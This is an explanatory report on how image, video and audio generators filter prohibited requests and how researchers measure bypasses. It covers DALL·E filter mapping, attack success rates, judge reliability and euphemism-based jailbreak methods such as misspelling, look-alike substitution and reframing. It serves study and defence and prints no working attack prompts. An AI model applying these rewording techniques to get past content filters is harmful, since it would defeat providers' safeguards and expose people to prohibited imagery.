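# How well refusal filters hold up in image, video and audio generators

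## How image, video and audio generators decide what to refuse

Image, video and audio generators are AI systems that make a new picture, clip or recording from a description the user types, called a prompt. The companies that offer them publish rules on what customers may not make, and enforce them largely through refusals. Software checks the request, the finished result or both, and if something appears to break a rule, the user gets an error message or a polite refusal.

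The rules are ordinary written policies. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card for one of the company's "Nano Banana" image generators, lists rules against hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content, dangerous content and medical advice that contradicts scientific consensus. The speech company ElevenLabs last updated its *Prohibited Use Policy* on October 9, 2026. The policy covers both what customers submit and what they create, and counts failed attempts to break the rules as violations.

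The material a provider can check depends on the system's inputs and outputs. Text-to-speech systems are the simplest case. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS (text-to-speech) preview* lists text as the only input and audio as the only output. Text-to-image systems originally took only text, but current ones also accept images, so a user can upload a photograph and ask for changes to it. Text-to-video systems now often produce sound as well. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) describes a video generator that accepts text, images, audio and video, and returns video with a soundtrack. A provider that wants to check everything in such a system has to cover all four kinds of input, as well as the video and sound in the output.

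### Refusals, bypasses and a cartoon character

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a famous trademarked cartoon character, and the provider has a written rule against drawing other companies' characters. If the system declines because of that rule, that is a policy-based refusal, whichever part of the system declines. A prompt filter, which checks the request before the generator starts work, might catch the character's name. The chat model that directs the generator might decline because its developer trained it to turn down such requests. This is a model refusal, a term that also covers a generator that declines because of its own training. Or the generator might draw the character, and an output filter, which checks the finished picture before the user receives it, might recognize the character and block the picture.

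If the request gets past all of these and the user receives the character on the bicycle, it is a bypass, whether or not the user meant to break the rule or even knew about it.

Several outcomes are easy to miscount. An error from an overloaded server looks like a refusal, but the policy didn't cause it. If a user asks for a trademarked character on a bicycle and gets an invented animal instead, the request has not been fulfilled, but the filter has not been bypassed either, because the policy permits invented animals. If the policy makes an exception for the trademark's owner, turning down the owner's request is a wrongful refusal.

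### The stages a request passes through

A blocklist is the oldest kind of prompt filter and takes the least computing power. It checks the prompt against a list of banned words and names and rejects any match, usually in a fraction of a second. Because it matches spelling without interpreting meaning, it rejects a harmless sentence that contains a listed name but lets through a description of the same character that leaves the name out.

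A prompt classifier is a model that estimates how likely a text is to fall into a prohibited category. OpenAI's *Moderation* documents one that outside developers can use for free. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories and flags the categories it judges to be violated. In OpenAI's own example, a frame from a war film scores about 0.86 for violence, which is flagged, and about 0.38 for graphic violence, which isn't. The model accepts text and images but not audio, and seven of the 13 categories, including hate and harassment, work on text alone. A hateful picture submitted without text therefore scores 0 for hate because the model doesn't check images for it. OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy and not as automatic decisions, so someone still has to choose the threshold.

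Other prompt filters check the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers a text encoder produces from the prompt for the generator to use. They measure how close this embedding is to those of known prohibited content, which catches some rewordings that a blocklist would miss. Like all prompt filters, though, they run before the image is generated, so they have to predict what it will show.

In many products a chat model sits between the user and the generator. It can use the conversation to judge what the user seems to want, then pass the request on, decline it or rewrite it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes rewriting that removes the names of public figures and makes branded objects generic, so a request for the trademarked character could produce a nameless cartoon animal. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting can change the meaning of a prompt, and that early versions sometimes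 added people that users hadn't asked for. The chat model also works from the words of a request, which it can interpret differently from the generator, and users can exploit this gap with euphemisms.

The next stage is the generator's own training, which, unlike the other stages, may involve no separate check. Developers can remove prohibited material from the training data so that the generator learns little about how to depict it. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI filtered out the most explicit sexual and violent images. It also loosened its broadest filters compared with DALL·E 2, because they had removed a disproportionate number of images of women and biased the model against generating them. Developers can also train some kinds of model to refuse. *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes conventional text-to-speech systems, which voice whatever text they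 receive, from systems built on large audio-language models, which handle both text and sound and have usually had safety training. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-audio, which is of the second kind, refused to voice more than 80% of the sentences in Ethos, a collection of hate speech. Providers of conventional systems must rely on filters before and after the generator.

An output filter checks the finished file. The wording of the request matters less at this stage because the filter can examine a character that appears in the picture, however the user described it. When the filter blocks a file, the time and computing power used to generate it are wasted. The file also lacks some relevant information, such as whether a real person agreed to appear in it or whether the user plans to pass it off as news.

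Sound and video add another difficulty because filters often check a reduced version of the output, such as a transcript, which keeps the words of a recording and loses everything else. *AudioGuard* (2026), a paper on a safety filter for audio, tested filters that read transcripts but left non-speech recordings out of the comparison, because a transcript would not reveal what they contained.

### How outsiders mapped DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3

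Providers tend to list their filtering stages without giving the order or the rules each one applies. Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, worked out much of this for two OpenAI image generators, DALL·E 2 and its 2023 successor DALL·E 3, without inside access. They sent requests, recorded which ones failed, and timed the failures. The timing helps show which stage caused a failure, because a blocklist can reject a request almost at once, whereas a filter on the finished image can run only after the image is generated.

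Villa and colleagues collected 25 words and names that DALL·E 2 always rejected, and made a misspelled version of each. They alternated between the two versions over repeated requests and took the median response time. DALL·E 2 rejected every correctly spelled word within 0.25 seconds. It rejected the misspelled ones too, but always took longer, and its response times varied much more. A blocklist probably caught the exact spellings, with a slower filter behind it catching the rest. Villa and colleagues suggest that the slower filter compared embeddings, though they could not confirm it.

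DALL·E 3's fastest rejection among 4,001 requests took 1.07 seconds, compared with less than 0.14 seconds for DALL·E 2. The delay fits a design in which a language model rewrites the prompt before any filter checks it, but a slower early filter would also explain it. Identical prompts sometimes failed and then succeeded, or the reverse, as one would expect if the system included a language model, since such models' answers vary between runs. Most rejections arrived within five seconds. A small second cluster arrived at around 12.5 seconds, slightly after successful pictures most often came back, which suggests a filter on the finished image.

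The researchers found firmer evidence for that last filter in the ChatGPT version. ChatGPT was sending the rewritten prompt to the user's browser without displaying it, so they could time the rewriting and the image generation separately. (They reported the leak to OpenAI, which acknowledged it.) Across 362 measurements, a threshold of 4.8 seconds separated the two phases almost perfectly. They then collected 40 error messages. Those that cited content policy clustered before the 4.8-second mark, when only text existed. Vaguer errors, which mentioned a problem with DALL·E, occurred only after it, and the researchers attributed these to the image filter.

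They also tested whether OpenAI had reused DALL·E 2's filters in DALL·E 3. Of 84 prompts given to both systems, DALL·E 2 accepted 11 that DALL·E 3 rejected, and DALL·E 3 accepted 8 that DALL·E 2 rejected. The rewriting might have accounted for those 8 by cleaning up the prompts before the old filter checked them. So the researchers gave DALL·E 2 100 of the most problematic rewritten prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted. It rejected 23, which showed that the filters were different.

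The rewriting itself acted as a safety measure. The researchers tried 42 English test prompts with three different openings, and 33 attempts produced a picture. They scored each original prompt and its rewritten version with OpenAI's moderation classifier, and the median score for harmful content was about 84% lower after rewriting. None of those 33 attempts involved a refusal, because the language model toned down the request and the generator drew the milder version.

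OpenAI's 2023 card lists the moderation classifier among the checks on messages between ChatGPT and its users, but Villa and colleagues concluded that the classifier was not part of DALL·E 3's rejection process. They found 19 prompts that the classifier flagged and DALL·E 3 accepted, plus 11 flagged rewrites that also became pictures. Both accounts may be right, since much of the testing went through the programming interface rather than ChatGPT, and the two could have different checks. OpenAI may also have changed the system or used another threshold, and an outsider can't tell which explanation is correct.

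The researchers mapped four filters in sequence: a refusal by the language model, a filter on the rewritten text, a filter on the embedding, and a filter on the image. They based the order on measurements, but their account of what happens inside each filter is partly conjecture, drawn from earlier studies and OpenAI's published cards. The first obstacle a request met changed from a list of words in DALL·E 2 to a model in DALL·E 3 that could interpret and revise the whole request.

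### The layers that providers describe today

OpenAI has since moved further in that direction by building image generation into the GPT-4o model itself, as a successor to the DALL·E series (*Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, 2025). In OpenAI's published tests, the system with only prompt and output blocking avoided prohibited output in 95.5% of cases and wrongful refusals in 94.1%. When the chat model could also refuse, those figures changed to 97.1% and 85.6%, which means that prohibited output fell by about a third and wrongful refusals more than doubled.

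OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes the current arrangement. Language models check each request against the policy before it goes to the generator. A separate "safety reasoning model", which OpenAI trained to reason about content policies and a prompt's intent, then checks all text and images going into the generator and the finished picture coming out. It can also consider an uploaded photograph together with the requested edit, which matters when neither would raise concern alone.

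Checking both the prompt and the image catches more violations than checking either alone. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) reports a test in which prompts designed to break the rules produced 3,112 images, 685 of which an automated judge found in violation. The prompt check would have caught 529 of the 685, and the image check 598. Sixty would have been caught only by the prompt check, 129 only by the image check, and 27 by neither. The card also reports that in "thinking" mode, where OpenAI trained the model to turn a bad request into an acceptable picture, 6.7% of images broke the rules before any blocking, compared with 22.0% in the standard mode.

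Whether the model or the filters prevent a harmful picture varies greatly by subject. In the tests for Images 2.5, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two new models, produced harmless pictures for 90.4% of the political test prompts, and the filters blocked 9.2%. For sexual content, 10.4% of the prompts led to harmless pictures and 89.1% were blocked. OpenAI ran these tests with its own judge and cautions that the prompts do not resemble everyday traffic.

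For video with sound, OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes checks on the prompt, frames of the finished video, transcripts of the audio and written descriptions of the scene. OpenAI acknowledges in the card that some deceptive content depends so heavily on context that classifiers cannot easily detect it. OpenAI also ruled out some uses entirely by leaving features out. At launch, Sora 2 did not accept existing videos for alteration or make videos of public figures from text. Google DeepMind is similarly restricting, for now, Gemini Omni Flash's ability to change what people say in a video. OpenAI withdrew Sora on April 26, 2026, according to the notice on its *Sora 2 is here* (2025).

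Google publishes less than OpenAI about how well its filters perform and more about what each one covers. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen*, a guide for developers who use the image generator Imagen, includes a table of content categories and the stage at which each is checked. According to the table, filters check both the prompt and the image for sexual content, violence, hate, celebrities and "third-party content", the category closest to the trademarked character. They check only the prompt for dangerous content, personal information, toxic language and vulgarity. If a request for dangerous content is worded innocuously enough to pass the prompt check, the table lists no check under that heading on the resulting image, though broader categories such as "prohibited content" might still apply. Google Cloud's equivalent table for Gemini's image generation follows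 the same pattern, with filters checking for sexual and violent content at both stages and for toxic and vulgar language only in the prompt. For Veo, a video generator, Google Cloud lists much the same categories and extends the checks to images and videos that users upload.

Developers can adjust some of this filtering. Imagen has a setting for how aggressively to filter. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters*, which covers the Gemini models, describes configurable filters, which score content by the probability that it is harmful, and others that nobody outside Google can change. Two products built on the same generator may therefore refuse different things. Refusals can also be hard to notice. Imagen returns an error message when its prompt filter blocks a request, but if its output filter blocks two of four pictures, the developer by default receives only the other two, with no explanation.

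Speech companies put much of their effort into controlling whose voice a customer may use. ElevenLabs' *Safety* lists customer vetting at sign-up, a block on cloning celebrities' voices, identity checks for the company's professional cloning tool, and the use of classifiers and human reviewers to detect abuse afterwards. The company admits that its safeguards sometimes block legitimate users and miss malicious ones, but does not say how often either happens.

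## Measuring how often filters fail

To measure how often filters fail, researchers repeatedly ask a generator for prohibited content and count the bypasses. They usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of tests that succeed:

ASR = successful tests ÷ all tests

Researchers have to decide what counts as one test, how many tries to allow, who or what judges success, and which system to attack. These decisions strongly affect the attack success rate (ASR), and published ASRs for DALL·E 3 range from 0% to 86%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that studies often compare ASRs that measure different things. They liken this to comparing two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one in a drug trial.

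### Prompts, images and repeated tries

Some studies calculate the attack success rate (ASR) by prompt and others by image. If 100 prompts produce three images each, and 10 of them produce one prohibited image apiece, the ASR is 10% by prompt but 3.3% by image. OpenAI counted images in its test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, where both checks would have missed 27 violations in 3,112 images, an ASR of 0.9%.

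Studies that count prompts often allow several tries and treat a prompt as successful if any of them works. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, a study of attacks on text chatbots, define the ASR for up to K tries in this way:

ASR = prompts with at least one success in K tries ÷ all prompts

When an attack counts as successful if any of K images per prompt succeeds, its success rate tends to rise with K even if the attack gets no better. For example, *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate of up to 74% on an old version of Stable Diffusion, using one automated judge. That rate is based on the best of four images per prompt, and it falls to 55% with one image per prompt.

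Comparing the success rates of two attacks can be meaningless if one attack had more tries than the other. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that reported ASRs of 89% and 31% for two attacks on the chatbot Llama 2. The attack with the higher ASR had 392 tries at each prompt, while the other had one. An attack that works on only 1% of tries has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392.

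Repeating a plain request can work almost as well as a sophisticated attack. The same researchers sent 160 undisguised, supposedly harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers vary widely. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as a success. The best purpose-built attack in an earlier study of that model scored 88%, although that study used a different judge.

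Nguyen and colleagues found something similar at an ordinary setting. Llama 2 refused all 50 of their undisguised requests when they asked each one once, but when they asked each one 100 times, an AI judge found at least one harmful answer to half of them. Villa and colleagues found that the image generator DALL·E 3 can be inconsistent too. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a system will keep refusing.

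### How the judge changes the result

The judge decides whether an output breaks the policy. People can do this for a few hundred images, but most studies produce far more, so they use software.

Nguyen and colleagues scored the same attacks with three automated judges. One attack translates harmful requests into languages that are rare in a chatbot's training data. It succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a judge that only checked for stock refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model with detailed scoring instructions. The researchers read 50 of the chatbot's final responses and found that 31 just translated the request back into English, without refusing it or providing harmful information.

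The language model wasn't always the strictest judge, though. For another attack, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, the ASR was 0% when scored by the classifier and 37.3% when scored by the language model. Researchers therefore can't convert one judge's ASR into another's by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

The measured attack success rate for images also depends on the judge. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Red Teaming for Implicit Vulnerabilities of Text-to-Image Models*, ran an existing attack called ART on the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Its success rate was 45.1% with Google's Gemma 3 model as the judge, 34.4% with the safety model LLaVA Guard, and 1.6% with Google's SafeSearch image classifier. These figures alone don't show which judge was right, because that takes human labels. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026) supplies human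 labels for a set of 400 generated images. Three automated checkers agreed with those labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images, and the lowest score belonged to the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion.

Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the distortion. It uses the judge's recall, which is the share of true violations that it flags, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of acceptable outputs that it wrongly flags:

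expected ASR = recall × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

When half of the images break the rules, a judge with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate gives an ASR of 47.5%, which is close to the truth. When only 1% do, the same judge gives an ASR of about 5.9%, and most of the apparent successes are false positives. A judge that works well on an unprotected generator can therefore be badly misleading on a commercial one, where true violations are rare. Repeated tries make this worse, because each extra image is another chance for a false positive.

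The judge can also make equally safe systems look different. In an example from the same paper, two systems each have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. But it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so it measures an ASR of 60% for one and 46% for the other.

Some studies have checked their judges and found less of a problem. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tests an attack on image generators and scores some of the results with two nudity detectors, NudeNet and Falconsai. Against one defense, the ASR was 80.0% with NudeNet and 86.3% with Falconsai. Against another, it was 55.8% and 59.0%. The largest gap between the two detectors was about 16 percentage points. Two people checked 100 of the results and agreed closely with each other and with the software. Most of the ASRs in that comparison were above 50%, where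 the formula predicts the least distortion from false positives.

Even with a perfect judge, a test can't show that a filter failed if the policy allowed the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at 10 prompts about political activities from an earlier study, which had reported an ASR above 80% in that category for two OpenAI chatbots. They concluded that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one prompt. Seven were borderline, and the policy permitted the other two.

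### How the target changes the result

An ASR also applies only to the system attacked. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) tested one attack, RPG-RT, on many image generators and used the same judge for all of them. For nudity requests, the ASR was 98% on Stable Diffusion 2.1, 31% on DALL·E 3 and 14% on a Stable Diffusion system with three defenses combined.

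A product's name doesn't fully identify the system being tested. OpenAI lets developers choose between two levels of moderation for GPT-Image-2, and the default is much stricter than the other. Providers can also change their filters without renaming the product, so an attack success rate from 2024 may describe a system that no longer exists.

### Checking the judges against people

In September 2026, researchers at White Circle, a company that sells AI security, published *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), a study that addresses several of these problems for commercial image generators. They labeled about 1,300 generated images themselves as "no or weak violation," "borderline" or "explicit violation," and counted only explicit violations as successes. They then compared their labels with the verdicts of automated judges from earlier studies. They also tested Gemini 2.5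 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, after giving it strict written criteria for each category.

The table shows how well the judges detected nudity. Each cell gives precision (the share of flagged images that were true violations), then recall.

| Judge | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 67% / 8% | 17% / 5% | 71% / 24% |
| InternVL2 | 35% / 79% | 29% / 95% | 33% / 95% |
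| CLIP-NSFW | 25% / 11% | 28% / 77% | 63% / 57% |
| Q16-CLIP | 27% / 57% | 22% / 9% | 80% / 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with written criteria | 67% / 70% | 56% / 91% | 68% / 71% |

The DALL·E 3 column covers 189 images, 53 of which human labelers considered explicit. Judging by the percentages, NudeNet found about four of the 53. InternVL2 found about 42 but also wrongly flagged about 78 other images. Gemini found about 37 and wrongly flagged about 18. Gemini was the best compromise, but about a third of the images it flagged were mistakes.

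Gemini scores each image from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted a score of 0.7 or more as a violation. On an overlapping set of 582 images, raising this cutoff to 0.8 increased precision from 70% to 95% but cut recall from 84% to 39%. The precision figures also depend on the mix of images, and the researchers deliberately included many with high Gemini scores. Precision would probably be lower in ordinary traffic, where violations are rarer.

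### What happened to the 86% and the 31%

In *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration*, Xu, Chen and colleagues report that their attack on DALL·E 3 succeeded in 120 of 140 trials (86%). They ran 20 trials in each of seven categories, such as violence, hate and sexual content, and allowed up to three rounds of revision per trial. They counted an image as unsafe if any of five image detectors flagged it.

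That rule makes false alarms likely. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested this group of detectors on 433 DALL·E 3 images from four nonsexual categories. Human labelers had found explicit violations in 20% of all the images and 24% of those the detectors flagged, so a flag barely raised the likelihood that an image broke the rules.

The White Circle team found no usable code or data for this attack, so they rebuilt it from the published description. They tested it on their own system, which combined the open generator FLUX.2 with OpenAI's moderation software, rather than on DALL·E 3. The attack succeeded on 55 of 75 prompts (73%) when scored by the kind of judge it originally used, but on only five (6.7%) when Gemini was the judge. It failed completely when the researchers tightened the moderation threshold. This is good but indirect evidence that the 86% figure is far too high. It is still unknown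 how many of Xu and colleagues' original images broke the rules.

Cao and colleagues generated 30 images for each of 10 prompts, and NudeNet flagged 31% of the 300 images. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran the published code on DALL·E 3 itself, using a different set of 33 prompts because the original 10 were not public. NudeNet registered a success for 17 of the 33 prompts, while Gemini classified three of the 990 images (0.3%) as successes.

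Their paper compares the 17 prompts with the three images, which makes the fall look steeper than it was. The three images could have come from as many as three prompts, or 9% of the 33. Cao and colleagues' own figure is a fairer comparison because it also counts images, and by that measure the rate still fell from 31% to 0.3%.

NudeNet's precision on DALL·E 3 was 67% in the table, and it was probably so wrong here because the attack had learned from its verdicts. An attack that is rewarded whenever a detector raises an alarm will get better at setting off the detector, whether or not the images break any rule. Machine-learning researchers call this reward hacking. When the White Circle team trained the same attack on Gemini's verdicts instead, 1.7% of its images passed the Gemini judge. Another attack scored 100% with Falconsai and 0% with Gemini. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive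 Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* compares Falconsai and NudeNet, so its human check supports its results better than the agreement between those two detectors does.

Some low scores have causes other than bad judges. The researchers also reproduced three older attacks, which succeeded 92% to 100% of the time on open generators, close to the published results. All three scored 0% on DALL·E 3, even with their own judges. DALL·E 3's defenses must have stopped them, perhaps because OpenAI had strengthened its filters since the attacks came out.

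### What the RISE attack achieved

Kharlapenko and colleagues also built their own attack, RISE, an automated, iterative search for prompts that get past the filters. RISE requested three images per prompt, and a prompt succeeded if at least one image was an explicit violation. The search used 2,500 image requests for each generator, and a second stage used up to 1,500 more to exploit what had worked best.

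The table gives the results by category. People confirmed the nudity successes, while most of the other figures are estimates. The last column gives Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement among the human labelers, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The kappa values for categories other than nudity come from DALL·E 3 images.

| Category | DALL·E 3 | Nano Banana 2 | GPT-Image-2 | Agreement (kappa) |
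|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.3% | 9.5% | 3.3% | 0.46–0.57 |
| Self-injury | 0.9% | 47.0% | 11.2% | 0.38 |
| Graphic violence | 5.4% | 20.9% | 19.1% | 0.37 |
| Hate | 32.9% | 21.3% | 31.0% | 0.24 |
| Suicide | 10.1% | 9.0% | 7.4% | 0.34 |

The nudity figures come from the second stage, so they are close to the best the attack could do. During the search itself, the human-verified rates were 5.2% on DALL·E 3, 5.7% on Nano Banana 2 and 1.5% on GPT-Image-2. The rate on a fourth generator, Leonardo.ai, was much higher, at 40.1%. Someone who typed a few requests without this preparation would probably succeed less often.

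In the second stage, Gemini alone would have given ASRs of 24.4%, 15.8% and 5.1%, but human reviewers confirmed only 55% to 65% of those successes. The GPT-Image-2 result rests on few cases. With three images per prompt, 1,500 requests cover at most 500 prompts, so 3.3% represents about 16 successes. A standard 95% confidence interval for 16 successes in 500 prompts is about 2% to 5%.

For the other categories, Gemini flagged too many images for the team to review them all, so they multiplied Gemini's ASR by its precision on a labeled sample. On GPT-Image-2, for example, Gemini's ASR for graphic violence was 38.1% and its precision was 50%, which gives a corrected ASR of 19.1%. This correction is rough because it applies a precision measured on single images to prompts with three images each, and it ignores violations that Gemini missed. For hate and suicide on the two newer generators, the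 precision comes from one person's labels on a small sample. The 0.9% for self-injury on DALL·E 3 is an exception, because people reviewed all of those successes.

The results vary so much by category that no single ASR can describe a generator. GPT-Image-2 was the strictest of the three on nudity but let through hateful images for nearly a third of prompts. DALL·E 3 almost never produced images of self-injury, whereas Nano Banana 2 did so for almost half of the prompts. (The comparison isn't quite even, because the researchers used a different AI model to write the DALL·E 3 prompts for self-injury and graphic violence.)

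### How far to trust the human labels

The human labelers often disagreed, especially about hate. The researchers point out that these judgments depend on context, such as whether a red liquid in a picture is blood. Some of Gemini's apparent mistakes may therefore be cases on which people would also disagree. The researchers ranked attacks only on nudity because agreement was better there and all the providers prohibit it.

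Two other studies report higher agreement between two labelers, with a kappa of 0.79 in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* and above 0.82 in *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models*. Both used a different version of kappa, meant for pairs of labelers, and the first study asked only whether an image was safe or unsafe. White Circle's labelers had three options and little guidance, and many of their images were near the line between acceptable and prohibited.

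A more serious weakness is that the labelers were also members of the author team and had an interest in the outcome. A company that sells AI security benefits if the filters built into generators look weak, and the inventors of a new attack benefit if older attacks look worse. Counting only explicit violations works against the first bias, since it lowers RISE's own score, but does not address the second. The researchers describe their reproductions of earlier attacks as best effort, and several of those attacks had relied on prompts or training data that the team could not obtain, so the originals might have done better.

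Outsiders can't fully check the results, because White Circle is withholding the successful prompts and the unsafe images to prevent misuse. The company has promised to release its code and some of the judging criteria, which would let them check parts of the method. The researchers also compared Gemini with six other AI models on the 582 images, and each model agreed with Gemini on 75% to 84% of them. The best-supported finding is that common judges are unreliable, because it doesn't depend on RISE working well and fits what other studies have found. People outside the company still need to confirm the exact ASRs for each generator.

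### From one prompt to a hundred

An ASR of 3.3% sounds low, but a user can try more than one prompt. If every prompt has the same chance p of success, and the prompts succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success in K prompts is

1 − (1 − p)^K

For nudity on GPT-Image-2, p is 0.033, so the chance of at least one success is about 49% with 20 prompts (60 images, at three per prompt) and about 96% with 100 prompts (300 images). On DALL·E 3, where p is 0.133, 20 prompts would give a chance of about 94%.

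Real attempts are unlikely to be independent. One person's prompts are often variations on a few ideas, and a filter that recognizes an idea will probably reject most of its variations. The same applies to the second stage of RISE, which drew its prompts from only five approaches per generator. Its successes may have come in clusters, in which case 20 similar prompts would give less than a 49% chance of at least one success.

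Sending the same prompt repeatedly can give a much lower chance of success than trying different prompts. If one prompt in 30 always works and the rest never do, a user who picks 20 different prompts at random has about a 49% chance of finding one that works, but a user who picks one at random and sends it 20 times has only a 3.3% chance. Real prompts are less extreme, but their success rates do vary. Chouldechova and colleagues found that making Llama 2's answers more random left the average success rate per try at about 20% over most settings, but gave more prompts some small chance of success, which raised the share that worked at least once in 49 tries.

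*Escaping Alignment* (2026), which models repeated attacks on language models, notes that averaging over prompts with unequal success rates produces an approximate power law. The share of prompts that have never worked then shrinks more slowly than the formula predicts, because the remaining prompts are increasingly the hard ones.

Some repeated attempts hardly count as separate ones. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes an experiment that made 100 attempts per request, using the same wording each time and a language model set to give its most likely answer. The answers differed only because of small variations in how the server processed batches of requests. The paper recommends that researchers report how many different responses they received.

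The formula can also underestimate the risk because it assumes that the user learns nothing from failure. RISE did learn from failed attempts, and its human-verified rate on DALL·E 3 rose from 5.2% during the search to 13.3% afterward. But providers can also learn from the attempts, and may block the user or fix the weakness before the hundredth prompt.

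## Euphemism: the same picture asked for in other words

In a euphemism attack, a user asks for prohibited content in words that look permissible. People also describe things indirectly without meaning to hide anything, so a filter can't treat every indirect request as an attack.

### Four ways to reword a request

A misspelling changes a word's letters but not what the user means by it. A trademarked character's name with one wrong letter no longer matches a blocklist, but the generator may still draw the character, because its text encoder splits words into fragments and some survive the misspelling. Some attacks use software to invent strings that look like nonsense to a person but that the encoder places close to the prohibited idea. The altered words in *MacPrompt* (2026) got past a blocklist every time. As text, the altered prompts resembled harmless prompts more than the originals,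 yet they produced pictures that closely matched those from the originals. Even so, misspelling is fairly easy to counter. When Villa and colleagues misspelled the words on DALL·E 2's blocklist, a slower filter behind it still rejected them.

Look-alike substitution replaces the name of a prohibited thing with the name of a harmless thing that looks similar in a picture. A provider can't simply block the harmless word, because the filter would then refuse ordinary requests. Huang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Perception-guided Jailbreak against Text-to-Image Models*, automated the method and tried it on 1,000 prompts in five categories. On DALL·E 3 they report success rates from 60.5% for pornography to 98% for illegal activity, but they counted any prompt that got past the filter as a success, whether or not the picture broke a rule. A rule against showing something also may not cover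 a harmless object that resembles it.

An indirect description identifies a person, character or thing by its attributes or associations rather than by name. *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models* (2025) uses language models to write such descriptions and attributes their success to ambiguity. Because a description has several possible meanings, a filter may find nothing clearly wrong with it. Each time the generator produces an image, it depicts one of those meanings, sometimes the prohibited one. If this explanation is right, repeating the same description will eventually produce a different result.

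Reframing keeps the content much the same but changes the setting, for example by presenting it as classical art or a medical diagram. Reframed requests are the hardest to classify, because an art student or a nurse might sincerely make the same request, and the policy might allow it.

### The filter-generator gap

All four kinds of rewording exploit the filter-generator gap, the difference between how the filter and the generator interpret a prompt. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, August 2026) formally defines this gap and tries to measure how much an attacker can gain from it.

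A prompt filter converts text into a verdict, while a generator converts the same text into a scene. Developers train the two for different purposes, usually with different text encoders, so two prompts can look very different to the filter and almost identical to the generator. Suppose F(p) is how strongly the filter recognizes a prohibited idea in prompt p, and G(p) is how strongly the generator recognizes it. A reworded prompt p′ exploits the gap when

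F(p′) is much smaller than F(p), and G(p′) ≈ G(p)

Both conditions matter because if G falls along with F, the prompt gets through but produces a harmless picture. Outsiders can't observe F or G in a commercial system, so Li and colleagues estimated them with publicly available models.

They identify two places where the gap arises. The first is how software splits up text. Some older filters erase any word outside their vocabulary by replacing it with a single "unknown" marker, whereas the encoders in many generators keep its fragments. The second is how each system handles a whole sentence. A filter built on a language model can follow a sentence's logic, but a generator's encoder responds mostly to which things the sentence mentions and much less to how they relate. The filter may therefore interpret a sentence more accurately than the generator, correctly classify it as harmless, and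 still fail because the generator draws something else.

To test the idea, Li and colleagues started with 150 unsafe prompts, 120 of them sexual and the rest about subjects such as violence and politics. They reworded the prompts without sending anything to the systems they planned to attack. They then tested them on six systems, pairing each of two prompt filters with each of three versions of Stable Diffusion. One filter, DistilBert-NSFW, is a small text classifier, and the other, ShieldGemma, is a language model that Google trained for moderation. Each prompt produced four images, and it counted as a success if an automated detector flagged at least one.

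On average, 62% of the reworded prompts passed the filter, but the attack success rate was only 29.2% with one detector as the judge and 33.3% with the other. About half of the prompts that got through therefore produced nothing that a detector flagged. The success rate was highest with the small classifier and Stable Diffusion 1.5 (50% and 53%) and lowest with the language model and a version called SDXL (14% and 23%).

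Li and colleagues also ran the look-alike method on their six systems. It got 61% of prompts past the small classifier, but the attack success rate (ASR) there was between 21% and 29%, depending on the generator and the detector. Counting only the prompts that pass, as Huang and colleagues did, can therefore make an attack look two or three times as successful as it is.

The difference was larger still on OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, where 93% of the reworded prompts produced an image but the attack success rate was only 27% with one detector and 40% with the other. The percentages fit a sample of 45 prompts, so 27% would be 12 successes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 16% to 41%. The other detector would have counted 18, including at least six that the first did not. Nobody checked the images by hand, and detectors of this kind did badly when Kharlapenko and colleagues compared them with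 human labels.

Several things could explain why so many of these prompts passed and so few succeeded. The rewording may have hidden the prohibited meaning from the generator as well as from the filter. OpenAI's system may have turned the requests into milder pictures, as Villa and colleagues had seen with DALL·E 3. Or the detectors may have missed real violations. We can therefore conclude little from the 93% about how safe GPT-Image-2 is.

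### Keyword filters with and without an attack

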